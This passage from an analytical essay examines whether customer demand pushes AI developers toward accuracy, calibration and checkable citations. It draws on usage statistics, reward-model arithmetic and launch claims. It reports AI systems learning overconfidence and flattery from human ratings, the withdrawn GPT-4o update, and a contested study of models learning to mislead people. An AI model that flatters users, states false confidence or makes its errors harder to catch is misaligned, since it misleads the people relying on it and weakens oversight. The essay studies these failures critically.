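The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues, described at the start, comes closer. Participants' bids depended on how many failures they had seen, which fits a market that rewards accuracy. But the failures always occurred on one kind of task, so the experiment didn't test whether people would pay more for a tool with predictable errors than for one that could fail on any kind of task. It also didn't vary citations or stated confidence.

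A study could isolate these properties by offering law offices subscriptions at randomly varied prices. Some offices would get an assistant like C, others one like B, and a third group one with B's accuracy but randomly placed warnings. If offices paid more for B than for the random version, they would be paying for warnings that work. The researchers would also have to track renewals, because an office might need months to learn whether the warnings worked. The same design could compare supporting citations with an equal number of irrelevant ones.

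### How much work customers hand over

Usage records show what customers do after they have chosen a product. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into *automation*, in which a person hands over a task with little further input, and *augmentation*, in which the person works on the task with the AI, learns from it or asks it to check something. Its *Economic Index*, published in September 2025, found automation in 77% of business use through Anthropic's API, which lets a company's own software call the model, and in about 50% of use on Claude.ai, the chat product.

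The trend since then has been mixed. By November 2025, the automated share on Claude.ai had fallen to 45%, while API use was still mostly automated, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that automation in API traffic "decreased sharply" in February 2026, although people still used the API far more often to hand over whole tasks. Part of the decrease may come from a change in what Anthropic was counting, because Claude Code had become a large part of the API sample and splits one job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately.

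The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5, but doesn't give an overall automated share for the API. Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the gap was because people delegated more of the work to Claude on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt.

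A difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model (0.26 points for Claude Sonnet). The product seems to affect delegation more than the model does, which fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers choose how much autonomy a system has. A customer who picks a product for convenience may therefore review less without deciding to.

These figures don't measure autonomy as defined earlier, because "automation" describes how people give instructions, not what they do with the result. A lawyer who asks for a translation in one message and then reads every line counts as automating, and so does a company whose software emails Claude's replies straight to customers.

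Experienced users also behave differently in different products. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude.ai for at least six months were more likely than newer users to refine work with Claude, and less likely to hand over whole tasks. In Claude Code, as described earlier, experienced users approved more actions automatically. Both comparisons leave out people who stopped using the product, so neither shows how one person's habits change.

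Companies that delegate heavily may still want tools for oversight. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring their work as a whole.

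This suggests that demand for oversight can grow as people delegate more, at least in a company that makes AI and uses it unusually heavily. But these tools differ from those the law office might buy. They help a person monitor a large volume of work, most of which nobody will read, whereas a checkable citation helps them verify a single claim.

### How ratings become a reward

Customers' preferences can also reach developers through training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The formula has the same form as the one for votes in Search Arena:

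Chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward for A − reward for B))

If raters choose a plain right answer over a hedged version of it in 70% of pairs, the plain version gets a reward that is 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Let g be this gap, which is what a hedge loses on a right answer, and let k be what a hedge gains on a wrong one. For an answer with probability h of being right, hedging raises the average reward only if:

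h < k / (g + k)

Suppose raters prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong answer in only 55% of pairs, perhaps because they often don't notice the error. Then k is 0.20 and the threshold is about 0.19, so the AI learns to hedge only on answers with less than about a 19% chance of being right. If raters prefer plain answers even when they are wrong, k is negative and the AI learns never to hedge.

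Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this kind of training produces whatever behaviour raters endorse, even when their judgements are biased. For example, raters who are tired or find answers hard to judge may prefer the longer one, and the reward model will learn that preference too.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced overconfidence in 2023 models to training on human ratings, and found that the raters had preferred answers without expressions of doubt. When models were told to express their certainty, 53% of confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of doubtfully worded ones. Guessing would have scored 25%.

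*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. Training on those rewards encourages a model to state high confidence regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a better-known study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, went further and reported that training on human approval made models more convincing but no better at the task, so people accepted more of their wrong answers. Researchers who later reviewed the code attributed much of this to bugs that made the training unrealistic, and they no longer found the effect after fixing one of the experiments. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes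 errors harder to catch, but the separate findings about raters and hedging don't depend on it.

Reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that their accuracy at preferring right answers to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. The paper proposes that a reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. The example above follows that order and still produces an AI that rarely hedges, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. The paper's correction finds a pattern inside the reward model that tracks hedging and reduces that pattern's influence. This lowered the bias in every model tested, and the corrected models favoured hedges more strongly when they were less certain.

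Developers sometimes use feedback from customers as well as from raters. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Early tests had suggested that users liked the update. The third premise held here, since customers' preferences changed the model, but they made it less honest. OpenAI reversed the change after public criticism, so it doesn't always follow users' immediate approval.

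### What developers report and advertise

Launch announcements show which properties developers think will attract customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) said that with web search, the model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It also reported a test of whether models recognise when they can't do a task, in which researchers removed the images from questions about images. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

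When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it highlighted a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, as progress on accuracy. A customer couldn't tell from that figure how the model behaved when it didn't know the answer. The independent test described earlier found that when Gemini 3 Pro didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining.

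Anthropic sells citations as a feature. *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* (2025) describes software that links Claude's claims to exact passages in documents the customer supplies, which is the kind of link a reviewer needs. In the announcement, the chief executive of Endex, a financial software company, reported that invented sources and formatting problems had fallen from 10% to zero and that answers contained 20% more references. The first figure bears on whether citations are genuine. The second counts references, and people in Search Arena preferred answers with more references even when the references were irrelevant. Neither figure measures how often a genuine passage supports the claim attached to it, or whether readers caught more errors.

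The strongest evidence for the third premise is that developers have released models that give up a little accuracy to make far fewer errors. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini did this on SimpleQA, in a comparison OpenAI itself published. Wrong answers have also become a smaller share of failures in Google's models, falling from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to about one in eight for Gemini 4 Carbon on the AA-Omniscience results given earlier. In most of its other failures, Gemini 4 Carbon gave a partly right answer or declined to answer. The test's questions changed between the two models, but not nearly enough to explain the fall.

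It isn't clear that customers caused this. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers and counts towards a widely read ranking, so Google could have been responding to the ranking. Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models guess because tests reward guessing, would expect a change in scoring to have this effect. Customers may still matter indirectly if they choose models by rank. They then don't need to observe abstention or calibration themselves, because a testing company does it for them. The company also decides for them how much wrong answers should count, which they may never have considered.

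### Whether an AI that often declines can make money

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, September 2025) that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers would quickly leave. Xing also objects that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service that handles so many questions. Xing thinks such caution makes commercial sense where errors are expensive, as in medicine, finance or chip design.

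Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred even wrong answers to refusals, which supports the first part of this argument. A rough calculation shows why the economics differ between customers. In the four-model study described earlier, a safeguard made GPT-5 give 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

| | Casual user | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a right answer | 10 cents | $5 |
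| Harm from a wrong answer | 2 cents | $50 |
| Lost from 7 fewer right answers | 70 cents | $35 |
| Saved by 30 fewer wrong answers | 60 cents | $1,500 |

With these invented values, the safeguard leaves the casual user slightly worse off and also gives them 37 more refusals, but it leaves the lawyer far better off.

Xing's figure of 30% is probably too high for ordinary use. Xing bases it on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of uncertain facts in training data, but the share of obscure facts in a body of text isn't a measure of how often people ask about them. A chatbot that searches the web and helps with recipes and emails would also have much less reason to decline to answer than a model taking a difficult factual test from memory.

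The objection about computation applies more to some methods than others. The safeguard in the four-model study at least doubles the computation because the model has to answer twice. Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to state its confidence with its answer, which adds only a few words to each response after training.

A developer also doesn't need to choose one level of caution for everybody. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini declined to answer far less often when they told it to guess. If a model follows such instructions well, it could guess more readily in a consumer app than in a legal one.

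Professional customers have reasons to pay for caution, and a satisfaction survey would miss them. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that lawyers remain responsible for their work and must verify AI output as much as the tool and task require. So a lawyer who signs a filing can use a link to the exact passage, however accurate the assistant is on average. Legal research companies advertise such links, but at least one, LexisNexis, also promised that its citations were free of hallucinations. Sales therefore can't show whether lawyers pay for sources they can check or for the assurance that they don't need to check.

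Liability can also make autonomous AI safer without adding a human reviewer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline worried about similar claims would probably find it cheaper to restrict its chatbot to quoting the published fare rules and declining everything else than to have staff review its answers.
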